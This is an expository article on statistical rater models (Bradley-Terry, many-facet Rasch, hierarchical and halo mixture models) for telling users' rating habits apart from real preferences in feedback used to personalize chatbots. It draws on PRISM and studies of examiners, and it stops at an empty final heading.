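# Separating Rating Habits from Preferences in User Feedback on Personalized Language Models

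## What does a user's feedback on a chatbot record?

A personalized language model is a chatbot that adapts its answers to the individual who uses it. Developers can build one from per-user feedback. They store the ratings, thumbs or choices that a person gives to the model's responses under a lasting user identifier. This record reflects both what the person wants, which developers hope to learn, and the person's rating habits, and the two are hard to separate. People who run school and language examinations have the same problem with their examiners and have built statistical models to deal with it.

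Suppose two users, Ana and Ben, ask a chatbot how to prepare for a job interview and receive the same answer. Ana scores it 85 out of 100 and Ben scores it 60. The answer may suit Ana's taste better, or Ben may be a harsh rater or have been in a bad mood that evening. They may also understand "good" differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that "helpful" can mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Or the gap may be due to chance, and Ben would have given 75 if asked again.

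The chatbot should answer Ben differently if the answer does not suit him, but if he is only a harsh marker, the answer already suits him and changing it could make things worse.

### Forms of feedback

A score, such as Ana's 85, is the most detailed kind of numerical feedback. A thumb up or down is a score with two levels. In a choice, the user picks one of two or more responses. In a ranking, the user puts several in order. A written comment can give the reason for the user's judgment, though a developer has to interpret it.

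Scores carry more information than rankings or choices. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, asked people for scores partly because researchers can convert scores into a ranking but not a ranking into scores. A choice also doesn't show how strong the preference was, since a person who scores two responses 85 and 60 would make the same choice as one who scores them 85 and 84. However, Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that scoring takes more mental effort, which adds noise, and that scores are harder to compare between people than rankings are.

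Even one person's scores, rankings and behaviour do not fully agree. In *PRISM-X*, a later experiment by Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), participants talked to four models, then scored and ranked them. The model with the highest score was also ranked first in 68.8% of trials. The model a person wrote to first, or wrote to most, was their stated favourite only about 30–39% of the time.

### How a model learns from feedback

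Most developers use feedback through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train a reward model on this feedback to score responses, then tune the chatbot to produce responses that score well.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual recipe for choices. The developer takes a language model and adds a small output layer that produces a single number instead of the next word. The model reads a prompt with the response that a person chose and gives it a number, then does the same for the response that the person rejected. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, turns the two numbers into a probability:

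P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j))

Here r_i and r_j are the rewards of the two responses. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of one unit gives 73%, and a lead of two units gives 88%. Training adjusts the model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is −log P, which is 0.31 when the model gave the user's choice a 73% chance and 1.31 when it gave that choice a 27% chance. Only the difference between rewards matters, so adding ten units to every reward does not change the probabilities.

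The developer then tunes the chatbot toward high rewards, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Some methods skip the separate reward model and train the chatbot directly on the pairs, using a version of the same formula. The developer can also use scores, either by converting them into pairs, so that a response scored 85 beats one scored 60, or by training a model to predict them.

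The standard recipe produces a pooled model, which fits everyone's feedback without regard to who gave it. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, describes the result as a fit to an average rater who matches no actual person. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the score from pooled comparisons depends on how the developer sampled and combined the judgments. Suppose 70 of 100 users firmly prefer short answers and 30 firmly prefer long ones. A pooled Bradley-Terry model gives short answers a lead of about 0.85 units, which corresponds to a weak preference, that of someone who picks the short answer 70% of the time. None of the 100 users has this weak preference, and a chatbot trained to maximize this reward will tend to give all of them short answers.

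A personalized model also takes the user as an input. In the version Kirk and colleagues tested in PRISM-X, each user identifier corresponds to a learned set of numbers, called an embedding, which the system places in front of the prompt. Each embedding mixes components that all users share, in proportions learned for each user. Training adjusts the shared model and the embeddings together, and a new user starts with a generic embedding. A simpler approach leaves the model unchanged and puts a written profile of the user into the prompt.

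A model that predicts scores can learn users' rating habits if its input also includes who gave each score. For example, it can reduce its errors by learning that Ben scores everything low, without learning anything about which answers suit him.

### Rating habits and passing conditions

A rater trait is a lasting tendency in how a person rates, whatever they are rating. If Ben gives low ratings to recipes in March and to code in September, and other users liked both, his harshness looks like a trait.

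Severity is the tendency to rate everything lower than other raters do, and leniency is its opposite. *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), Thomas Eckes's guide for language examiners, published by the Council of Europe, calls severity the most prevalent rater effect. In its data, two trained examiners marked the same 21 essays on a four-level scale. They gave the same mark to five essays, and one examiner gave the higher mark to all of the other 16. Yet the two put the essays in a fairly similar order (a correlation of 0.66), so much of their disagreement was about how generously to mark. The many-facet Rasch model estimates severity from patterns like this one.

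Scale use is how much of the rating scale a person uses. One user puts every answer between 45 and 65, from the useless to the brilliant, while another swings from 5 to 95. Raj models both severity and scale use with a straight line for each user:

score = slope × reward + offset + error

The offset is the constant that a user adds to every score, and the slope is how many points the user gives per unit of quality. If Ana's slope is 20 and Ben's is 5, an answer one unit better earns 20 more points from Ana and 5 more from Ben, even if both see the improvement equally clearly. A straight line fits some habits poorly, such as giving only 1s and 100s.

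The halo effect occurs when a user's overall impression of a response influences their ratings of its separate qualities. Suppose a chatbot answers a tax question in a warm, reassuring tone but gives the wrong filing deadline. A user who likes the tone may rate the answer 90 for both friendliness and accuracy, which makes the second rating a poor measure of accuracy.

A rater state, by contrast, is temporary. Ben scores everything 15 points lower after a night shift and is back to normal by the weekend. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, count mood, attention and emotional regulation as parts of a rater's state, and let the rewards in the Bradley-Terry formula depend on it. States that vary independently around a stable preference act like extra noise, and their effect averages out as judgments accumulate. The effect remains if some states are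 common and push judgments in the same direction. In one of the paper's illustrations, a fifth of all judgments come from raters in an altered state, which makes them 15 percentage points more likely to prefer a certain kind of response. An even split then becomes 53 to 47, however many judgments the developer collects. These numbers are hypothetical, and nobody has measured such an effect in RLHF data. But the same logic applies to a single user. If Ben only opens the chatbot after night shifts, his state will be indistinguishable from a trait in his ratings.

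### What goes into one score

All of this fits into one equation for a score y:

y = average + user offset + response quality + user-by-response preference + state + noise

The table defines each term and gives two accounts of the scores from Ana and Ben, with invented numbers.

| Term | Meaning | If habit explains the gap (Ana / Ben) | If taste explains the gap (Ana / Ben) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | The mean score over all users and responses | 65 / 65 | 65 / 65 |
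| User offset | How far this user's scores lie above or below other users' in general | +13 / −12 | 0 / 0 |
| Response quality | How far this response lies above or below the average response, for users in general | +7 / +7 | +7 / +7 |
| User-by-response preference | How much better or worse this response suits this user than the terms above predict | 0 / 0 | +13 / −12 |
| State | A temporary shift in all the scores a user gives during some period | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
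| Noise | Whatever is left, such as a slip of the hand or a careless reading | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Score | The sum | 85 / 60 | 85 / 60 |

Both accounts fit the data perfectly, so telling them apart takes more than one score from each user. If Ana and Ben also rate a second, weaker answer and give it 70 and 45, the gap is still 25 points, which favours the habit account. If they give it 50 and 75, the gap has reversed, which a constant offset cannot explain.

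Personalization needs the fourth term, which contains the preference signal, the part of a user's feedback that shows which responses suit that user better than others. The equation defines this signal in relative terms, so if Ben dislikes everything the chatbot writes, his dislike goes into the offset, where it looks just like harsh marking. This does no harm when the chatbot only has to pick the better of two answers for Ben, but it matters a good deal if a company wants to know whether he is satisfied.

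A user's personal interpretation of "good" ends up in the preference term instead. If Ben always takes "helpful" to mean "actionable", he will consistently favour step-by-step answers. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that consistency checks cannot catch this, because such a rater is perfectly consistent. Psychologists would call this a failure of measurement invariance, because the same score means different things for different people. A chatbot that serves only Ben can use his definition of "helpful", but a company that compares helpfulness scores across users is comparing measures of different things.

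The equation also simplifies by giving every user the same slope, so differences in how users use the rating scale have to be added separately, as in Raj's formula. It can't represent a halo effect because it describes a single overall score.

A user's state and noise can change a score substantially, even when the response stays the same. Ghafouri and colleagues found a user who rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply, on three occasions and gave it 10, 50 and 100. Another user gave 87 and then 54 to an identical neutral answer about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model. These cases do not show how much scores typically vary, because the researchers selected them for differences of at least 15 points.

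### The PRISM dataset

Both of those users took part in PRISM, the public dataset that much of the research in this area relies on. Kirk and colleagues collected it between November 22 and December 22, 2023. They recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and 68,371 scored responses, about 46 per person. Each score is linked to a pseudonymous user identifier, which most feedback datasets lack.

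Participants first filled in a survey about themselves and what they wanted from AI. The researchers then asked each participant to have six conversations: two on any subject, two on something that reflected their values, and two on a controversial topic. The participant wrote an opening message, up to four models answered it, and the participant scored each answer by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The software stored the position as a number from 1 to 100 but did not display it, so that earlier numbers would not influence later ones. The model with the highest score continued the conversation and offered two alternative replies at each turn, which the participant also scored. At the end, participants rated that model on qualities such as factuality and safety and commented on the conversation in their own words.

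The opening turn of a conversation is the most useful for separating habits from preferences. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) note in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* that comparing answers within a conversation holds both the person and the prompt constant. Someone who rates harshly therefore does so equally for all four models. Participants also spread their scores widely, with a median gap of 52 points between the highest and lowest in a conversation. Comparing different people is harder because participants wrote their own prompts. Some prompts recurred (14 people asked whether God exists, or a close variant), but two people rarely scored the same text.

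PRISM also contains much less conversation per person than months of ordinary chatbot use would produce. Chen and colleagues count a median of six conversations per person and a maximum of seven. The conversations averaged 3.4 turns, and the whole task, including the survey, took about 70 minutes. Someone who has one chatbot conversation a day passes that median within a week and reaches 90 conversations in three months. Among the 530 participants who returned for PRISM-X in September 2025, daily use of language models had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%.

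The setting was also unusual. The researchers paid participants to score every answer, steered most conversations toward values and controversial topics, and told the models to keep answers to 50 words or fewer. Users of an ordinary chatbot usually see one answer at a time and decide whether to rate it, so they may give feedback mostly when an answer delights or annoys them.

The short time span is probably the most serious limit for studying rating habits. A participant who was tired or irritable for those 70 minutes would look like a severe rater in PRISM, and the original scores could not show that the same person would have rated less severely the next day.

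## How do rater models separate a harsh rater from a poor response?

Once Ana and Ben had both scored a second answer, their ratings began to show whether Ben marks harshly or has different tastes. Rater models make the same kind of comparison across many people and responses at once. The standard one is the many-facet Rasch model, which John Michael Linacre published in 1989.

### The many-facet Rasch model

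The model builds on a formula that the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960 for test questions with right and wrong answers. In Rasch's formula, a person's chance of success depends on their ability minus the difficulty of the question. The same idea works for a thumb up or down if the quality of the response replaces ability and the severity of the rater replaces difficulty:

log(P_up / P_down) = quality − severity

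The left side is the log-odds of a thumbs-up, measured in logits. The formula has the same form as the Bradley-Terry model, but it compares a response with the rater's standard instead of with another response.

A scale with more levels consists of steps, from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2 and so on. The many-facet model applies the formula to each step and adds two terms:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = quality − criterion difficulty − severity − threshold_k

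P_k is the probability that the rater gives score k, and P_(k−1) is the probability of the score just below it. Each response has one quality value, which is the same for every rater. Criterion difficulty matters when people rate several criteria separately, since a high score for accuracy may be harder to earn than one for friendliness. With a single overall rating, this term drops out. Each rater has one severity value, which the model holds constant across responses, criteria, steps and the whole period of the data, although real severity may drift over time. Each step from k−1 to k has its own threshold. If raters often give 3s but rarely give 4s, the threshold for 4 is high.

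To turn the log-odds into probabilities, we give the lowest score a weight of 1. Each step up multiplies the weight by e raised to the right-hand side of the equation. The probability of each score is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights.

### A worked example

Suppose a scale has scores of 0, 1 and 2 with thresholds of −1 and +1, the criterion has a difficulty of 0, and the response has a quality of 1. Ana's severity is 0, so her log-odds are 1 − 0 − 0 − (−1) = 2 for the step from 0 to 1, and 1 − 0 − 0 − 1 = 0 for the step from 1 to 2. The weights for her three scores are therefore 1, e² = 7.39 and 7.39 × e⁰ = 7.39. Ben's severity is 1, which lowers his log-odds to 1 and −1, so his weights are 1, e = 2.72 and 2.72 × e⁻¹ = 1.

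| Rater | Chance of a 0 | Chance of a 1 | Chance of a 2 | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (severity 0) | 6% | 47% | 47% | 1.40 |
| Ben (severity 1) | 21% | 58% | 21% | 1.00 |

Ben's expected score is 0.40 points lower than Ana's for the same response. The gap shrinks near the ends of the scale because scores can't go past them. For a response of quality 4, Ana's expected score is 1.95 and Ben's is 1.88, both close to the maximum of 2. A straight-line model such as Raj's would subtract the same number of points at every quality level.

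In practice the developer knows only the scores and has to estimate the qualities and severities from them. Suppose Ana and Ben each rate a shared batch of 100 answers and another batch of 100 from their own chats. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the thresholds are known and that all the answers within a batch are equally good. Ana averages 1.00 on the shared batch and 1.40 on her own, while Ben averages 0.60 and 1.00.

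Fixing Ana's severity at 0 gives the scale a zero point. Her average of 1.00 on the shared answers then implies that their quality is 0. Ben rated the same answers, so their quality can't explain his lower average. A severity of 1 lowers the expected score to 0.60, which matches his ratings. Ana's average of 1.40 on her private batch implies a quality of 1, as in the table. Given Ben's severity, his average of 1.00 on his private batch implies the same quality. The two batches are equally good, although Ben's raw average is 0.40 points lower.

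This would not work without the shared batch. The expected score depends only on quality minus severity, so Ben's average of 1.00 would fit a harsh rater with good answers just as well as an average rater with mediocre ones. The shared batch provides linkage between raters, which the model needs and ordinary chatbot feedback mostly lacks. The example also assumes that Ben had no particular dislike of the shared answers. If he did, the model would count that dislike as severity.

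### How the model finds its estimates

With real data, a program estimates all the terms together by looking for the values that make the recorded ratings most probable. According to Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)*, part of the manual for Linacre's program Facets, the total score expected under the model for each rater must equal the total that the rater gave, and the same must hold for each response and each criterion. The program estimates the thresholds from the number of times raters gave each score. It starts from rough values, compares expected with observed totals, adjusts the estimates and repeats until the totals match.

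The program uses only the ratings that exist, so it doesn't need scores for responses a user never saw. But a user who has only given thumbs up has no finite severity estimate, because the expected total stays below the user's actual total no matter how lenient the estimate is. Shrinkage solves this by pulling the user's estimate toward the population average.

As with Bradley-Terry rewards, only differences between estimates are meaningful, so the model can show that Ben is harsher than Ana but not whether both are too harsh.

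If the data fit the model well, a response should get the same quality estimate whichever raters scored it, apart from chance error. The Council of Europe guide calls this the most important advantage of Rasch models. This advantage depends on all the ratings measuring the same underlying quality, and chatbot feedback differs most from an examination in this respect.

### Scale use and consistency

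The basic model gives all raters the same thresholds, so it can't describe a rater who keeps to the middle of the scale. A common extension estimates separate thresholds for each rater, which are far apart for a rater who keeps to the middle and close together for one who often gives extreme scores. On the scale from the example, a rater of severity 0 with thresholds of −1 and +1 gives a response of quality 0 the middle score 58% of the time. The figure is 91% with thresholds of −3 and +3, and 33% if both thresholds are 0.

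Uto and Ueno, in *A generalized many-facet Rasch model and its Bayesian estimation*, add a term for how consistently each rater responds to quality:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = consistency × discrimination × (quality − difficulty − severity − rater's threshold_k)

Discrimination is how sharply a task's scores separate good work from bad, while consistency is a property of the rater. If Ana's consistency fell from 1 to 0.5, her chance of giving a 0 to the response in the table would rise from 6% to 16%, and her expected score would fall from 1.40 to 1.27. Her severity would be unchanged, but her scores would be a less reliable guide to quality.

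Different parameter values can give this model the same predictions. For example, doubling every rater's consistency and halving every task's discrimination has no effect on them. Uto and Ueno therefore require the discriminations to multiply to 1, the task difficulties to sum to 0, and each rater's thresholds to sum to 0. They also use priors that assume each parameter is probably near a typical value, which shrinks the estimates toward those values when data are scarce.

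Severity is easier to estimate than scale use. In a simulation with five raters who each gave 90 ratings, the typical error was 0.09 for severity, 0.34 for the rater's thresholds and 0.39 for consistency. With 500 ratings from each rater, these errors fell to 0.08, 0.18 and 0.13. PRISM has fewer ratings per person than either version of the simulation and, unlike the simulation, very few responses that several people rated.

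The researchers also tested the model on essays by 34 university students, who wrote on four topics and marked each other's work. Ten other students marked the essays after being told to grade in particular ways. The model gave high severities of 0.77 and 0.81 to the two told to grade strictly, and a severity of −0.67 to the one told to grade leniently. However, it also gave a severity of 0.80 to a student told to use mostly 1s and 4s, so the estimates describe a pattern in the scores but can't show why a person produced it. The researchers expected three students who had only 15 seconds to read each essay to be inconsistent, but the model did not identify them as such.

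The gain in accuracy was modest. Uto and Ueno repeatedly estimated the students' ability from different random sets of ratings and checked how well the results agreed. With five ratings per student, the average correlation was 0.65 for the generalized model and 0.60 for plain averages. With ten, it was 0.77 and 0.72, respectively. Doubling the number of ratings therefore helped more than switching from plain averages to the generalized model. The test favoured the models somewhat, because the researchers had estimated the rater terms from the complete data.

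A discrimination term makes a model more flexible, but the Council of Europe guide notes that models with this term do not have the invariance of Rasch models. Once consistency differs between raters, a response's total score is no longer enough to estimate its quality, because the estimate also depends on who gave each score.

### Many ratings of the same response

If a company asks 1,000 users to rate one chatbot answer, it will learn a lot about that answer but little about how good the chatbot is in general, because the question may have been easy. Examiners face the same problem when they try to measure a student's writing ability by having several markers read a single essay.

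The many-facet model can overstate the precision of its ability estimates if its quality term stands for the student, because it then treats each marker's score as separate evidence about that student. Patz, Junker and colleagues (2002) explain in *The Hierarchical Rater Model for Rated Test Items* that the estimate of ability appears to become infinitely precise as the number of markers grows, even though the student has written nothing new. The problem doesn't arise when the quality term stands for a single response, as in the example with Ana and Ben.

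Treating ratings of the same answer as independent can greatly understate the uncertainty in a chatbot's average rating. Suppose a chatbot gives five answers, with a variance of 1 between answers and a variance of 1 in the ratings of each answer. With one rating per answer, the standard error of the chatbot's average is 0.63. With 100 ratings per answer, it falls to 0.45 and can hardly go lower, because there are still only five answers. Counting all 500 ratings as independent would give a standard error of 0.06.

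The hierarchical rater model adds a layer between ability and the ratings. Each response has an ideal rating, the score that a rater without bias or error would give it. The student's ability and the difficulty of the question determine how likely each ideal rating is. The actual ratings then scatter around the ideal one:

P(score k) is proportional to exp(−(k − ideal rating − bias)² / (2 × variability²))

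Here a severe rater has a negative bias, whereas in the Rasch model severity is positive. A rater whose bias lies between −0.5 and +0.5 gives the ideal rating more often than any other score. Variability measures how widely a rater's scores scatter for responses with the same ideal rating. Adding more raters cannot reduce the uncertainty about a student's ability below what it would be if the ideal ratings were known.

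Patz and colleagues compared the many-facet and hierarchical models on simulated tests in which three raters marked five answers from each of 500 students. For the weakest student, whose true ability was −5.64, the many-facet model gave a 95% interval of −4.11 to −1.97, which misses the true value. The hierarchical model's interval, −6.46 to −2.28, contains it. The simulation favours the hierarchical model because the researchers used that model to generate the data.

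Real data support the same conclusion. In *The Hierarchical Rater Thresholds Model for Multiple Raters and Multiple Items*, Molenaar, Uluman and colleagues (2021) analysed four teachers' ratings of 150 students' answers to ten mathematics questions. They fitted several hierarchical models and two simpler versions without the layer for individual answers. On a measure of misfit where values up to 0.08 are acceptable, the hierarchical models had values between 0.06 and 0.08, and the simpler ones had values of about 0.18. The teachers' severity also depended on the question. One teacher's estimate was 0.45 units below a reference colleague's on one question and 0.54 units above it on another.

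For personalization, the hierarchical correction matters mainly for anchor responses, which many users rate. Most answers in ordinary chats have at most one rater, so they have no repeated ratings to correct for.

### OpenAI's summarization ratings

*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applies the many-facet model to ratings that OpenAI collected for an early study of learning from human feedback. Fifteen trained raters scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 on content coverage, factual accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 systems. Most were language models trained in different ways, but the count also includes human writers and a baseline that copied the article's first three sentences.

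The raters agreed only moderately. Weighted kappa measures agreement beyond chance and counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. It ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for factual accuracy. Two raters gave exactly the same accuracy score 68.5% of the time, but kappa is lower because most raters gave so many 7s that they would often have agreed by chance.

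In the model's estimates, three raters were consistently lenient, three were relatively severe, and Rater 10 appeared to keep to the middle of the scale. To measure this last tendency, the researchers calculated how widely each rater's thresholds were spread. However, they explain the measure inconsistently, linking the avoidance of high and low scores to closely spaced thresholds in one passage and to widely spread thresholds in another. The second explanation matches the formula, as the example with thresholds of −3 and +3 shows. Uto and Ueno also find that a score becomes more likely as the thresholds on either side of it move apart. The description of Rater 10, whose thresholds were widely spread, therefore holds. Many of the individual estimates came from few ratings, though, so their exact values are uncertain.

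The adjustment changed the ranking of the systems. On raw averages, T5, a supervised model, ranked first among the language models, followed by a model trained on human-written news summaries and then a model trained with human feedback. After the adjustment, two models trained with human feedback ranked above all the other models and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that the raw scores misrepresented the systems because lenient raters had scored some systems and harsh raters had scored others.

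This explanation is doubtful for two reasons. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so a harsh rater would have lowered the scores of all 19 systems by similar amounts, and severity alone should have had little effect on the ranking. A simpler model without rater terms also produced part of the change, moving the third-placed system into second place.

The larger problem is that the researchers fitted the model separately for each system, after a joint version proved impossible to estimate. Each fit has its own zero point, like the one Ana's severity set in the example, and they don't describe putting the 19 fits on a common scale. A difference in estimated quality between two systems may therefore come partly from the separate fits. They also had no independent measure of quality to show which ranking was more accurate. They present the analysis as a proof of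 concept. It shows that a rater model can pick out unusual raters in feedback on language models, but it gives much weaker evidence that the new ranking is better than the old one.

### Does the scale hold for other raters?

A developer might calibrate a scale on one group of people and then use it for everyone else. This works if new raters differ from the original group only in severity. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) tested such a scale in *Rating the Raters*, with language models as the new raters. They started with 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated on ten questions about hate speech, from whether the comment was respectful to whether it called for genocide.

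The researchers kept the comment scores and question difficulties they had estimated from the human ratings. They then asked nine language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the same questions about 70 of the comments, and estimated each model's severity on the human scale. In this study, a severe rater needs more convincing before calling a comment hateful. All nine models were less severe than the median person.

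Severity did not explain all of the difference. When the researchers let each model's severity vary by question, 30 of the 90 adjustments were statistically significant. The models applied the general label "hate speech" more readily than their overall severity predicted, and mostly applied the labels for dehumanization, violence and genocide less readily. One comment described violence against disabled people. About 88% of both people and models rated it as a call for violence, but 75% of people and only 11% of models rated it as a call for genocide. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that the models interpret the more extreme questions more literally.

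The models' ratings matched people's much more closely in the order of the comments than in what each question measured. When the researchers built a new scale from the models' ratings of 5,990 comments, its ranking correlated at 0.92 with the human one. A calibrated scale can therefore rank responses well for a new group even when measurement invariance fails for individual questions. This evidence compares language models with people, and two groups of human users may differ less than that. Still, the difference in what the questions measured resembles the earlier problem of users who understand "helpful" in different ways, which one severity number per user can't correct.

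### One quality per response

All of these models assume that a response has the same underlying quality for everyone. This assumption suits examination boards, because a student's grade should not depend on the examiner's taste. In personalization, it rules out the differences between users' preferences, which developers most want to learn about.

Suppose Ben is no longer harsh but prefers step-by-step answers. Most users find step-by-step and short answers equally good, with a quality of 1 on the scale from the worked example. For Ben, step-by-step answers have a quality of 2 and short ones a quality of 0, so his average ratings are 1.71 and 1.00. If he has rated equal numbers of both, the many-facet model gives him a severity of about 0.14, close to average, and expects a score of 1.35 for either kind. His preference therefore appears only as misfit, with his ratings averaging 0.35 points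 above the expected score for step-by-step answers and 0.35 points below it for short ones.

In the equation for Ana's and Ben's original scores, severity corresponds to the user offset with its sign reversed, and quality to response quality. The rater model has no separate term for the user-by-response preference, so that preference falls into the residual, the difference between the actual and the expected score, along with passing moods and noise.

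Residuals, the differences between actual and expected ratings, can be large even after the model allows for severity, criteria and thresholds. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted the model to eight people's ratings of 1,600 summaries on a five-point scale, and the typical residual was 0.89 points. Nobody knows how much of this reflects taste. Cong and colleagues name disagreement between raters, poor model fit and missing structure as possible causes.

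More flexible rater models can make a user's taste even harder to detect. Uto and Ueno's model could treat Ben as an inconsistent rater and give his ratings less weight, because his scores follow the shared quality less closely than other people's do. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest flagging raters with extreme estimates for retraining, which makes sense for paid annotators but not for a customer who likes numbered steps. According to the Rasch position stated in Winsteps, data that don't fit the model give a distorted picture of the quality the scale should measure, although they may contain important information about something else.

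For a personalized chatbot, the residuals include the preference signal. A developer can look for it by adding a term for each combination of user and response type, much as Sachdeva and Boudol did for each combination of model and question. Unlike noise, taste should push Ben's residuals in the same direction whenever he rates a step-by-step answer. But the developer has to decide in advance which types of response to compare, and Ben has to rate enough answers of each type for the pattern to be distinguishable from chance.

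## Can a halo effect be told apart from responses that are good all round?

When someone rates the same response on several criteria, the many-facet model leaves a residual for each rating, and these residuals are often correlated. Suppose Ana gives one answer 90 for friendliness and 90 for accuracy, and another answer 40 for both. The first answer may really be friendlier and more accurate, or its tone may have influenced her accuracy score.

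### True and illusory halo

Psychologists call a correlation between ratings true halo when the qualities themselves are correlated, and illusory halo when it comes from the rater. Illusory halo can result from the rater's overall impression, one striking feature, or a failure to understand how two criteria differ.

The correlation between a rater's scores for different qualities mixes halo error with true halo, the actual correlation between those qualities. In *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* (1993), Murphy, Jako and Anhalt concluded that researchers could not separate the two in most field settings, and proposed a moratorium on halo indices as outcome measures in applied research. Correlations between ratings may also reveal little about how closely the qualities are actually related. In an experiment in *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, participants rated sets of videotapes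 that varied widely in true halo. These differences had only a small effect on the correlations between their ratings, and the effect was reliable only when the differences were extreme.

A better design gives each criterion to a different rater, so that one person's impression can't spread from one score to the next. *Differentiation of Illusory and True Halo in Writing Scores* (Lai, Wolfe and Vickers, 2015) compared six groups of raters who scored student essays. Four groups each scored one criterion, another scored several, and the last gave only overall scores. The researchers found evidence of illusory halo in the group that scored several criteria. But they could distinguish at most two underlying qualities in the scores, so some of the overlap may have been real. Separate raters can also share a halo if the same feature of an essay influences all of them.

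### Looking for halo in the residuals

George Engelhard looked for halo with the many-facet model in *Examining Rater Errors in the Assessment of Written Composition With a Many-Faceted Rasch Model* (1994), which covers 264 compositions and 15 raters. Two of the raters showed signs of halo. They seemed to judge each composition as a whole instead of criterion by criterion.

A common tool for detecting a halo effect is a fit statistic called the mean square, which compares the size of a rater's residuals with the size the model predicts. A value of 1 means the two match. Eckes and Jin (2022) explain in *Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment* that halo can move this statistic in either direction. If the criteria are about equally difficult, a rater with a halo gives more uniform scores than the model predicts, and the value falls below 1. If the criteria differ a lot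 in difficulty, the model predicts different scores for each, so uniform scores produce large residuals and a value above 1. Careless rating also raises the value, so a poor fit doesn't show which problem a rater has.

### The mixture model

Jin and Chiu (2022), in *A mixture Rasch facets model for rater's illusory halo effects*, built halo into the model itself. They assume that there are two classes of raters, normal raters and halo raters:

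log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = quality − (1 − x) × (criterion difficulty + criterion's threshold_k) − x × (common difficulty + common threshold_k) − severity

Here x is 0 for a normal rater and 1 for a halo rater. For a normal rater, the term with the common difficulty disappears, which leaves the many-facet model with separate thresholds for each criterion. For a halo rater, the criterion's own difficulty and thresholds disappear instead, so the rater applies one common standard to every criterion. The difficulties of the real criteria must sum to 0, so the common difficulty is 0. Halo raters can still differ in severity.

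Suppose friendliness is an easy criterion (difficulty −1.5) and accuracy is a hard one (difficulty 1.5). Scores run from 0 to 2, the thresholds are −1 and +1 for both criteria, and the response's quality and the rater's severity are both 0. A normal rater's expected scores are 1.57 for friendliness and 0.43 for accuracy, while a halo rater's are 1.00 for both. The table gives the chances of two pairs of scores.

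| Scores for friendliness and accuracy | Normal rater | Halo rater |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 36% | 4% |
| 1 and 1 | 13% | 33% |

If the two classes are equally common, someone who gives a 1 for both criteria is about 2.5 times as likely to be a halo rater as a normal one. After five such responses, the odds are about 93 to 1. But the model can identify a halo only if the criteria differ in difficulty or thresholds. If friendliness and accuracy did not, the two columns would be identical, and more responses would not help.

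Nobody knows the qualities, difficulties or classes in advance, so a program draws thousands of sets of values for them that are plausible given the ratings. The estimated probability that a person is a halo rater is the share of draws in which that person's x is 1.

In Jin and Chiu's simulations, the model identified halo raters accurately as long as each rater had assessed enough people, and more criteria made the classification more accurate. Eckes and Jin report that it put over 99% of raters in the right class with a cut-off of 50%. When the simulated raters had no halo, it estimated severity and difficulty as well as the ordinary model did.

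Leaving halo out of the model biased the estimates for the criteria and for rater severity, but not those for the people whose work the raters assessed. In the example, if a third of the raters have a halo, the average scores are 1.38 for friendliness and 0.62 for accuracy, so the two criteria look closer in difficulty than they are. For a response of quality 2, a halo rater's expected total is 3.42 points and a normal rater's is 3.13, so a halo rater who mostly sees good responses will look lenient. A developer who only wants to know which responses are better overall may therefore lose little by ignoring halo. Halo matters more to a developer who wants to know whether users find the chatbot inaccurate.

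The model also defines halo narrowly. It gives each response a single quality, so it treats friendliness as easier than accuracy by the same margin for every response. A warm but wrong answer doesn't fit this pattern, and the model has no term for a user who rates that answer's accuracy higher because they like its tone. Its halo class covers raters who ignore the differences between criteria in general. Someone who is strict about friendliness and lenient about accuracy could give the same uniform scores and end up in that class.

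### Two sets of examination essays

Eckes and Jin applied the model to essays from TestDaF, a German language examination for international students. In the first data set, 18 raters scored 307 essays on three criteria. In the second, 12 raters scored 206 essays on nine criteria. Both used a four-level scale.

Only one rater in the first data set was more likely than not to have a halo, with a probability of 74%. In the second, three raters had probabilities of 95% or more, and two others had 59% and 64%.

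The evidence against the three raters is weaker than these probabilities suggest, because the mixture model did not fit either data set better than the ordinary many-facet model. In the second data set, two measures of fit were almost equal for the two models, and a third favoured the ordinary one. Eckes and Jin point out that the raters scored few essays, about 36 each in the first data set and 30 in the second. Many of the criteria were also similar in difficulty, which makes halo harder to detect.

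Allowing for halo hardly changed the test takers' rankings. They moved by an average of 1.3 places out of 307 in the first data set and 0.8 out of 206 in the second. In an earlier analysis of the same data, allowing for raters who keep to the middle of the scale moved them by about four places. *Does Rating Time Predict Illusory Halo?* (2026) extends the method by including the time raters take onscreen.

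### Language models as raters

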